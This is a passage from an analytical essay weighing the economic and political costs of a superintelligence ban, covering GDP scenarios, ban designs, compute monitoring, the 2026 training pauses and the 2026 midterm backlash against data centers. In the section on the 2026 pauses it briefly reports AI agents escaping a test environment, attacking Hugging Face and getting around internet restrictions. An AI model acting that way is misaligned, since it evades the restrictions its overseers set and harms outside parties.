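Both cases understate the loss by leaving out bank failures and the spending that laid-off builders would cut in turn. They also overstate it in part by counting household spending on imported goods, since losing that spending would cost the United States nothing. The totals are national, so they don't show how losses would vary by place. A county where work stopped on a half-built data center could suffer badly even in the mild case, while most of the country hardly noticed.

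The dollar's behavior is harder to quantify. In 2008, investors around the world sought safety in US government bonds, which held down American interest rates when the economy needed it. Gopinath has urged economists to test their models against a crisis in which investors don't do this. Borrowing costs could then rise during the crash, and the Fed's rate cuts would achieve less.

All these estimates also leave out what AI might have contributed later. In the IMF's bust scenario, investors pull back after AI disappoints them, so much of the value they lose reflects gains that AI was never going to produce. A government that halted AI development could give up real gains. Forecasts of those gains vary widely. Bivens cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.15% a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, which expects closer to 1.5%, with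 a third of that coming at the expense of other technologies. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would leave the economy about 1.5% larger and Goldman's full figure about 16% larger. If a law prevented gains of the size Goldman expects, the lasting loss would far exceed the recession in the severe case. However, both forecasts concern AI in general, and much of the gain could come from systems that a superintelligence ban would leave in use.

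## What a superintelligence ban would stop and what it would leave running

The mild and severe cases above assume that spending and share prices fall. The too-big-to-ban argument holds only if a superintelligence ban would cause that fall, which depends on what the ban forbids. One current proposal would forbid almost every large training run, and another would put a rising limit on them. A moratorium on data-center construction would not restrict training.

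### Four designs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It limits each training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip carries out:

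- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the limit. If an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing, carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would reach the limit in about seven hours. Nobody would therefore need a cluster of that size for training. The treaty would also keep any group of more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, inside monitored facilities. A group of 16 could stay outside them, but would take about five years to reach the limit.

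Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, existing models would stay in use, and new chips could still go to monitored data centers. The treaty would restrict research into more capable general AI, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. It would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so few jobs would disappear directly. They accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, possibly for decades.

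ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence everywhere but opposes a unilateral American ban on new data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI systems now in use. Under their proposal, countries would regulate and monitor the precursors without banning them. They also suggest export controls on countries that build data centers "above a certain level" and sanctions on those that automate too much of their economies, but they don't say what either level should be. Depending on those levels, the proposal could hardly affect the spending planned for 2027 or could end the buildout, so its economic cost is still unknown.

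Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit whose head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the project's scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't step in. Under the plan, the United States and China first declare all their computing infrastructure and halt new training runs, while existing models keep running, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. After long negotiations, training resumes in monitored data centers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that today's companies would go on training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause at roughly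 the level of top human experts.

The running costs of Plan A look small. Monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez's 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

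The location of the new data centers under the plan matters more for US growth. The scenario puts America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival power could seize or destroy them, so that neither side can keep its new computing power if the deal collapses. Global spending on AI could then keep rising while much of the spending inside the US disappeared. The data center in the earlier example added $4 billion to US GDP. If it stood in Mongolia, only the $1.5 billion of American equipment would still count, as an export.

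A moratorium on data-center construction would reduce American output most directly, since each canceled project would remove the full $4 billion. It would also do little to stop superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour point out that developers could train in the data centers they already have, build new ones abroad, or put the money into better algorithms. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equivalent to the early language model GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000 for the original. Companies that already own data centers might gain from a moratorium, because customers would have to compete for the existing space.

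| Design | Training | Running existing models | Research | Data-center building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Restricted for general AI | Allowed at monitored sites |
| ControlAI's prohibition | Banned for superintelligence, otherwise regulated | Allowed but monitored | Regulated, with no limits given | Allowed up to an unstated level |
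| Plan A | Halted, then allowed under a rising ceiling | Allowed | Public, with some methods banned | Allowed, partly abroad |
| Construction moratorium | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Designing a ban to protect investment can make it less safe. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the AI Futures Project for letting computing power pile up during the slowdown, since anyone who broke the deal could then reach superintelligence very quickly. Some critics would go further than Scher and colleagues and dismantle the chip factories. If governments agreed, their ban would do far more damage to chipmakers, and the third premise would be much stronger.

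### How much computing goes into new models

Supporters of a ban answer the economic objection by arguing that existing AI could keep running and earning money. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, recommends allowing this to reduce the material and political burden of a ban. Kokotajlo goes further, claiming that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy over 20 years as much as the internet did. Companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, so he may well be right that much of the benefit from current models is still to come.

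The reply is strongest if most AI computing already serves customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. If the three companies used half of theirs for training and research, a ban on both would idle that half, or at most an eighth of the world's AI chips. The total idled would be higher because Google and Meta also develop advanced models. The estimate of 16 million assumes that chips start work about three months after their sale. If installation takes longer, fewer chips were running and the three developers had a larger share.

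The assumption that developers use half their chips for training and research is shaky. IFP, an American think tank, calls the division between training and inference highly uncertain, though it thinks the evidence points to a rough balance. The EA Crux Project, an online reference site, reports, crediting Epoch, that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 (EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*). On those figures, nearly 70% of OpenAI's computing spending went into developing models. OpenAI now has far more customers, but it has also bought far more computing power for research, so the 2024 split is a poor guide to the present one.

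Some computing is also hard to assign to a developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers on their own clouds, and that the developers may not be able to switch those chips to research. The two developers also record these sales differently. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a partner's cloud, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI reported $20 and did not pay for the computing.

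Revenue from existing products is large and growing fast. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. Together that is about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the hyperscalers have other customers and their equipment lasts for years, but it suggests that the hyperscalers are building mostly for sales they expect later.

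Existing data centers could probably stay in business on current products. A server rack rented out only half the time would still pay for itself in about a year and a half, according to the Bank of Italy economists' figures.

A training ban would make new data centers harder to justify because it would leave many existing chips idle. Suppose a company uses 50 chips for training and research and another 50 to serve customers. A ban would free the first 50 to serve customers too. If customer demand doubles every year, the company will need all the spare chips within a year. If demand grows by 25% a year, that will take a little over three years. Until then, the company would buy new chips only to replace old ones. The ban could therefore stop most new orders for a while, even if it never mentioned data centers and every existing product stayed on sale.

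One of Kokotajlo's milder proposals would have the same effect on a smaller scale. As an early step, he suggests requiring developers to use 80% of their computing for customers and at most 20% for research and development. A developer that now splits its chips evenly would have to move 30 of every 100 to customers, raising its capacity to serve them by 60%. Prices for AI services would probably fall, which would benefit customers more than investors.

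### What investors are paying for

Barnett gives the strongest reason to doubt that a narrow ban would be cheap. As AI spreads through the economy, he expects people to make large investments on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, and he cites the current data-center buildout as an example. He uses this to explain why governments may find restraint politically difficult, and he doesn't estimate a fall in share prices. But if share prices include expected profits from future models, banning those models would lower share prices even if sales of current models didn't change.

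The invented example below divides the value of two companies, an AI developer and a hyperscaler, by where investors expect their profits to come from. Each company is worth $1,000 billion. The value of future AI is net of the cost of developing it, which a ban would also save.

| Billions of dollars, all invented | AI developer | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI products | 300 | 150 |
| Other present products | 0 | 700 |
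| Expected future AI | 700 | 150 |
| **Value before a ban** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| After a ban that removes 30% of the future value | 790 (−21%) | 955 (−4.5%) |
| After a ban that removes all of it | 300 (−70%) | 850 (−15%) |

The 30% case represents a law aimed only at superintelligence, assuming investors expect most future profits to come from less powerful systems. The last row is closer to Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would forbid nearly all new frontier models. In both cases the developer loses several times as much as the hyperscaler, because the hyperscaler still has its search engine, shops or office software.

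For ordinary savers with index funds, the four hyperscalers matter more than Nvidia, because they make up about 17.5% of the S&P 500 and Nvidia about 6%. Nvidia's profits depend on its customers expanding, so its shares could fall further than theirs. If Nvidia lost half its value and the hyperscalers lost 15%, the index would fall by about 5.6%, much less than the 20% in the previous section's mild case. But other companies' shares would probably fall too, and an investor who thinks most of the hyperscalers' value lies in future AI would expect a much larger loss.

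Investors would also react before a ban took effect. If they saw a 20% chance of a ban that would cut the developer's value from $1 trillion to $300 billion, they would price the company at $860 billion. It would lose $140 billion while lawmakers were still debating, and another $560 billion if the ban passed. If lawmakers rejected the ban, the shares would recover.

The same reasoning applies to Plan A, which begins with a complete halt in training that governments promise to lift. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicted a "huge" crash because investors would fear that the halt might become permanent, or that governments would reverse progress in other ways. He guessed that the crash would be 30–50% as large as the one that would follow if governments dismantled the chip supply chain. Another commenter replied that investors would also see a good chance of training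 resuming soon, and thought even 30% might be about double the right figure. Both figures are guesses, but the disagreement suggests that the wording and credibility of a promise to resume training could matter as much for share prices as the length of the halt.

Plan A would also cost developers' shareholders money by requiring companies to publish their methods and letting rivals in several countries catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity with many equivalent products. That competition would benefit customers and keep data centers busy, but it would reduce the profits on the developer's present products, which the example leaves unchanged. A plan could therefore preserve AI spending and still wipe out much of the value of today's leading companies.

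### If inspectors can't trust the chips

The exemption for existing models works only if inspectors can tell running a model from training one. Because both often use the same chips, a company could claim to be serving customers while it trained a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and later adding tamper-resistant monitoring to the chips. Alexander reports that the technology Plan A needs would take one or two years to get ready.

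Barnett warns that if that technology fails, or if rival governments merely suspect that someone can defeat it, those governments could demand to see everything that runs on the chips. Companies with confidential customer data would resist this. As a last resort, governments could switch the chips off or disconnect them and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That "would eliminate the economic benefits of continued inference", he writes. In the invented example, the developer would lose its remaining $300 billion, and the hyperscaler would fall to $700 billion, 30% below its starting value. Businesses that had built AI into their work would also lose it, and calculations based on AI companies' shares would not include that loss.

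The economic cost of a ban therefore depends partly on whether engineers can make monitoring work. If they can, governments can stop training and keep most of today's revenue. Otherwise, they may have to choose between a weak ban and a very expensive one. A country acting alone wouldn't need to satisfy a suspicious rival, so it could avoid this choice. But it would get less protection, because developers elsewhere could continue.

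A ban could also affect models that are already on sale. The draft treaty exempts them on the grounds that they are safe enough, but Barnett would count a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. Developers increasingly use their best coding models for AI research. Leahy and Alfour describe Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Regulators might decide that some of the newest and most profitable models don't qualify for the exemption. They would then have to monitor how companies use those models or take them off the market.

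The line between training and use is also becoming less clear. Some current models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question. If a developer could make a model dangerous just by running it for longer, a limit on training alone wouldn't be enough. Governments would also have to restrict some inference, which would reduce some of the revenue that the exemption was meant to protect.

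### The pauses of 2026

In late summer 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their training. OpenAI acted after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

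Amodei then called for slower development in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Later that month, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

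If investors and hyperscalers had expected these events to lead to a long halt, spending plans should have fallen. But Amazon and Alphabet still expected to increase spending in 2027, which suggests that neither company thought the slowdown would last. The hyperscalers' plans for 2026 also barely moved between July and October, but this is weaker evidence because by then only two months of the year were left and most of the equipment was already on order.

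The companies that paused were also not the ones making these plans. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and a hyperscaler still collects rent under a long contract when its tenant stops training. If the tenant gives up the chips, a competitor may take them. Alphabet would have struggled to cancel its purchase commitments within weeks, even if its managers had wanted to.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Nvidia's unusually low multiple of expected profits in September may have reflected fear of a slowdown, but investors may also have thought the spending boom would end for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that had paused, had not yet listed their shares, so there was no daily price from which to judge what investors thought of them.

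The hyperscalers' one-day fall at the end of October came just after they confirmed they would keep spending heavily. Some of their investors might therefore welcome a law that forced all four companies to spend less at the same time, although Nvidia's shareholders would not. In November, investors paid a record sum for Anthropic shares despite its chief executive's call for slower development. They may have thought a slowdown would do the company little harm, or that it wouldn't happen.

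These events are weak evidence about a binding ban, mainly because everyone could expect the pauses to end. Two weeks is about 0.6% of a server's typical six-year life. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept selling their existing models and could restart training whenever they chose. Anthropic had already withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* explains Anthropic's reasoning that holding back a model does little good if rivals release dangerous ones, and that a company at the frontier can do useful safety research and press for regulation. Anthropic promised to keep its original commitments only if it had a substantial lead. Investors who knew this had good reason to expect any voluntary pause to be short.

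A binding ban would probably cause a larger fall in share prices than the 2026 pauses did, since companies couldn't end it when they chose. But it would harm a developer less in one respect, because a ban that covers everyone would also stop the rivals that can take customers from a company that pauses alone. The 2026 pauses therefore don't give even a clear lower limit on how much a ban would damage an individual company.

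Rising interest rates at the time make the evidence even harder to interpret. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits most. A rise from 5% to 6% takes 13% off the value of profits due in 15 years, but less than 2% off profits due in two years. Higher rates therefore lower the present value of future AI profits much as a ban would, so shares in AI companies could have fallen further than others that autumn even if nobody had mentioned a slowdown.

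Economists try to separate such causes by looking at short periods around an announcement and comparing a stock's movement with the rest of the market's. Suppose Nvidia normally moves 1.5% for each 1% move in the S&P 500, and it falls 5% on a day when the index falls 2%. The general market accounts for 3 percentage points of the fall, which leaves 2 points for news about AI or about Nvidia itself. This method works poorly for the September calls. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, when American stock markets were closed, and by Monday Trump had already rejected new guardrails on AI, according to Axios. Investors therefore had to react to a prominent call for restraint and the president's refusal at the same time.

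## How an economic loss becomes a political cost

By the rough estimates above, a fall in AI spending and share prices could cost the United States between 0.6% and 2.5% of GDP in a year. The fourth premise of the too-big-to-ban argument is that voters and lawmakers would punish whoever caused such a fall. Political scientists have good evidence that governments depend on private investment and that voters react to bad economic news. But in November 2026, while the economy was growing quickly, Americans elected many candidates who had promised to restrict the data centers behind the boom.

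### Why governments need investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that markets punish some reforms automatically. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Companies would lay off workers or move abroad without anyone organizing it, because each would be protecting its profits. A government can't order companies to invest or hire, so it has to make investing and hiring attractive. Politicians foresee the unemployment and don't propose the reform, even if no business leader has spoken to them.

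Lindblom wrote in 1977 of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* finds a recent example in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

A superintelligence ban could trigger the same kind of punishment, even if no company threatened anyone. If the ban left Microsoft with more chips than its customers needed, Microsoft would cancel its next data center because the building would lose money.

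However, Lindblom was writing about business in general, and AI is only one industry. A government that frightens AI investors can still turn to homebuilders and carmakers for investment, and they may be able to borrow more cheaply once AI companies stop competing with them for loans. The pressure on politicians is therefore weaker than Lindblom's argument suggests, unless the ban sets off a crash in which other businesses stop investing too.

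*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) uses a formal model to test the broader claim that every capitalist government must protect the owners of wealth. It concludes that the claim is false once a suitable set of taxes and transfers is in place, because investment can then continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners. But it also finds that investment falls before these policies take effect if people expect them.

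A simplified example shows how both results can hold. An owner has $100 of profit, which she can take out of her business now or reinvest for a year at 10%. The government taxes her profits at 50%, but only when she takes them out.

| | Take the money out now | Reinvest, take it out next year | Reward for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $110 | +10% |
| Tax in force in both years | $50 | $55 | +10% |
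| Tax starts next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

The permanent tax halves what the investor can spend but doesn't change her reward for investing. If the government announces the tax a year ahead, she does better by taking her money out immediately.

A ban differs from a tax because it forbids some investments outright, and no transfer makes a forbidden training run profitable. But as with a tax, a long debate over a ban could discourage companies from building data centers before the law has made anyone safer. The debate could also speed up the activity that lawmakers want to stop. A developer that expects a limit on training next year has a reason to train its largest model this year, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a global prohibition might stockpile chips.

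### Voters and the recent economy

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reviews scores of studies, from the United States and elsewhere, which found that voters tend to re-elect governments when the economy is healthy and remove them in hard times. Conditions in the election year seem to matter most. In the paper's own data on American counties, the president's party also does better where income per person has grown.

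Voters can punish politicians for a downturn without working out who caused it. Earlier research that Healy and Malhotra cite found that voters punish governments even for droughts and floods. Politicians who passed a superintelligence ban could therefore take the blame for a crash that would have happened anyway. Refusing a ban would protect a president only if the boom continued, because AI shares could also collapse for commercial reasons and voters might punish the president for that.

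The timing of a loss may matter as much as its size. In the mild case described earlier, growth slows from 2.3% to 1.7% for a year. If a president signed a ban soon after taking office, growth could return to normal well before the next presidential election, although output would still be lower than without the ban. Members of the House of Representatives are elected every two years, so they would have much less time before their next election. In the severe case, with a recession and a 50% fall in share prices, any politician would struggle to stay in office until the economy recovered.

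### A few people with a lot to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often get their way against much larger ones. A person with a large stake has good reason to pay for a campaign, while a person with a small stake is better off letting others pay.

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $200 million and raises the chance of defeating a ban by 10 percentage points. If the ban would cause a 30% fall in Anthropic's shares, its seven founders would lose about $6.4 billion each on average, so the campaign would be worth about $640 million to any one of them. One founder could pay for all of it and still expect to gain about $440 million. For a saver who would lose $2,200 from her index fund, the campaign would be worth $220, but she has little reason to donate $50 to it because her donation would not noticeably change the result.

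Supporters of a ban have the same difficulty as the saver. If the ban prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who never gave money or time to the campaign and foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. He argues that their leaders got their jobs partly because they believe in building advanced AI, and that they expect to gain enormously from it. He adds that the companies might use their own AI systems to persuade the public.

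The midterms showed that heavy spending can fail to win a prominent race. Musk spent $224 million on elections in Texas, and both of his preferred candidates lost, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. This is weak evidence because it comes from one state, and his candidates might have lost by more without his spending.

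Money probably has more influence over details that few voters follow, so an industry that couldn't defeat a popular ban might still be able to weaken it. For example, hardly anyone would notice if lawmakers raised a compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, but the change would allow training runs a hundred times larger.

Olson's reasoning also helps explain why data centers have such effective opponents. A new data center can raise electricity bills and strain the water supply in one place, so its neighbors have a lot at stake and can easily find one another. In Trenton, a small city in Ohio, neighbors gathered signatures after learning that one was planned, and 80% of voters then approved a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). The dangers of superintelligence aren't concentrated in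 one town, so a ban on it has no equally obvious local base of support.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

Voters would see the loss if a ban hurt the economy, and they could look up who had voted for the law, but they would not see a disaster that the ban had prevented. Healy and Malhotra's main study, on natural disasters, suggests that politicians get little reward for prevention.

They compared American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief in the three years before the election, such as payments to farmers whose crops had failed. They did the same for preparedness, such as flood defenses, and then estimated this relationship:

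Vote for the president's party = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's previous vote + county effect + year effect

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. Relief and preparedness spending are measured as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so that a few counties with huge payments don't dominate the result.

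The estimate for relief was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero.

Yet preparedness was the better use of public money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next four-year election cycle. That is a saving of about $7 per dollar in one cycle, and about $15 in all after allowing for interest and for defenses that wear out. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

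Voters may not reward disaster preparation because they can't see how bad a disaster would have been without it, though the study did not test this directly. Another possible explanation is that a later president gets the credit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either. The study's strongest evidence suggests that how people received the money mattered. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, although everyone could see it. Voters may simply have been rewarding checks. The study shows that prevention can go unrewarded, but it is weaker evidence that this happens because voters can't see the benefits.

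Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care little about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, whereas the earlier study inferred preferences from election results rather than asking people, as Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out. In the 2021 survey, 69% would prioritize prevention over relief and 20% would prioritize relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government, and it stayed ahead after respondents had considered arguments for relief.

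Respondents also preferred imaginary governors who spent more on prevention. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests people weren't just giving answers that made them look good. Gilens and colleagues think prevention may earn few votes because voters seldom hear about it. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

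A superintelligence ban would be far better known than a county's flood defenses, so a candidate could win votes by campaigning on it before it had prevented anything. Keeping those votes would be harder. Suppose a ban passed in 2029 prevented a disaster in 2031. At the next election, voters would see lower share prices and no disaster, and an opponent could claim that the danger had never existed. Voters could not test that claim as they can with floods, by comparing a protected town with an unprotected one.

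The asymmetry could reverse after a smaller AI disaster, because voters would see the damage and could blame the politicians who had blocked a ban. This couldn't happen if AI killed everyone, since no voters would be left. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave voters an early example of what a smaller disaster might look like, though the harm it did was far from catastrophic.

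### How politicians use the growth figures

The Spokesman-Review reports that Trump and his advisers took the high estimates of AI's share of growth as evidence of an economic renaissance that regulation must not hold back. Sacks made this case to the public in his posts. Critics such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, took the same figures as evidence that the economy was dangerously dependent on AI.

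Both readings rely on estimates that many economists now consider too high, but neither side has much reason to prefer a lower figure. Ocasio-Cortez's reading also shows that accepting the first premise doesn't commit anyone to protecting the industry, because dependence can be a reason to become less dependent.

Trump refused to slow AI in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for more caution. By 14 September he had rejected new guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

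He makes his economic case most plainly when he warns that communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor", as quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). This claim is about lost income and would apply even if no other country were developing AI.

Rivalry with China is a separate reason to refuse a ban, though opponents often combine it with the economic one. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation" and "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues. Either objection could persist if the other went away, whether through an agreement with China or a crash in AI shares. When a president refuses mainly because of China, economic exposure isn't blocking the ban, so the refusal isn't evidence for the too-big-to-ban argument.

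### What the polls ask

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. That position is easier to accept than a permanent ban, because people could hold it whether they expect scientists to solve the problem in two years or never.

Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll which found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development. Neither figure measures support for a ban, because a person can worry about extinction without wanting a ban, and a six-month pause is a much smaller request than an open-ended prohibition.

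None of these results, as reported, measures what people would give up. Gilens and colleagues reminded their respondents that more spending on disasters might mean higher taxes. Pollsters could do something comparable for superintelligence by asking people whether they would still want a ban if it took 15% off their retirement account or raised unemployment by a percentage point. Support would probably fall, but no one knows by how much.

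Data centers are also unpopular. Slade and colleagues report that 70% of Americans disapproved of them in a Gallup poll in March. In a Pew survey cited by FOX 2 Detroit, 58% said they disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes or communities. The Pew result is more useful for judging political cost because it measures opinions of politicians.

### The governor of Texas and the midterms

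Texas had more reason than most states to protect the data-center boom. It accounts for about a quarter of the data-center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development".

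In August 2026, three months before an election, Abbott changed course. Slade and colleagues report that he paused new data-center connections to the power grid during an energy audit. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the policy as a halt to new permits and report that the state kept issuing some until it shut down its automatic system. Abbott had a practical reason to act, because companies had asked to connect projects needing roughly 200 gigawatts, more than double the grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts. But Nazzaro and Frazin link his switch, and those of other Republicans, to the growing backlash.

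His opponent, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She became the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than three decades.

Democrats also gained control of Congress and flipped the governorships of Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to its *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate, David Crowley, had opposed any moratorium, but a Republican pushed him into supporting one during the campaign, and he won.

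The backlash had already defeated Stuart Adams, a Republican and the longest-serving president of the Utah Senate. Adams had championed a proposed AI campus of up to nine gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake, and in June he lost his party's primary by 43% to 34%. Two county commissioners who had supported the project also lost.

Voters also approved most local measures to restrict data centers. Slade and colleagues count 44 successes out of 47, and other trackers give slightly different totals. The measures drew only about 266,000 votes in all, 77% of them in favor of restrictions. Many of the measures were in places where residents already faced a proposed project, so the margins are a poor guide to national opinion.

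Data centers do not account for the whole Democratic victory. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% was the lowest of the five issues listed, compared with 89% for the cost of living and 90% for government corruption. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Still, candidates won in large states while promising to restrict an industry that the president had tied to prosperity. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters punish any threat to AI investment.

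### Does opposing a data center mean supporting a ban?

Attitudes to data centers overlap with attitudes to AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters oppose having a data center in their community. People who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for a fear of "being replaced by AI". A local data center may be the only part of AI that people who want to stop it can vote against.

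Many of the complaints about data centers would apply to any large building that used as much power and water. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere were worried about water. In Georgia, voters removed two Republican utility regulators in 2025, after household electricity bills from the state's main power company had risen on six occasions in two years, to an average of $175 a month, according to the Associated Press's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Alex Roark, a former federal communications official, told Broadband Breakfast that voters objected to a few people holding so much power over their lives, and weren't deciding for or against AI.

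A voter who worries about water could be satisfied if a data center were built in another state instead. Companies may well respond to local bans by moving their projects, as some analysts told The Free Press Journal, and AI training would continue. A superintelligence ban might do nothing for that voter, since it could leave every existing data center running. A voter who fears losing control of AI would want the superintelligence ban and would not be satisfied by moving the data center. The two groups may therefore not support the same federal law, even if they can elect the same governor.

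The local votes also involved a much smaller economic sacrifice than a national ban would. In an earlier CBS News poll, more people thought data centers would be good for local tax revenue than bad, yet many still didn't want one nearby. This suggests that some people are willing to give up money. But a town that rejects a data center gives up only its own share of the tax revenue, and its residents keep their index funds and any benefits of AI built elsewhere. Under a national ban, they couldn't leave the cost to other places.

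### Credit for growth and blame for losses

The president's party lost the midterms even though the economy had been growing quickly and the S&P 500 had almost doubled in three years. Total wages had barely risen after inflation. In a January speech, Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, named the AI ecosystem and wealthy consumers as the economy's two engines. A worker with few shares may have felt little benefit from either, while her electricity bill went up.

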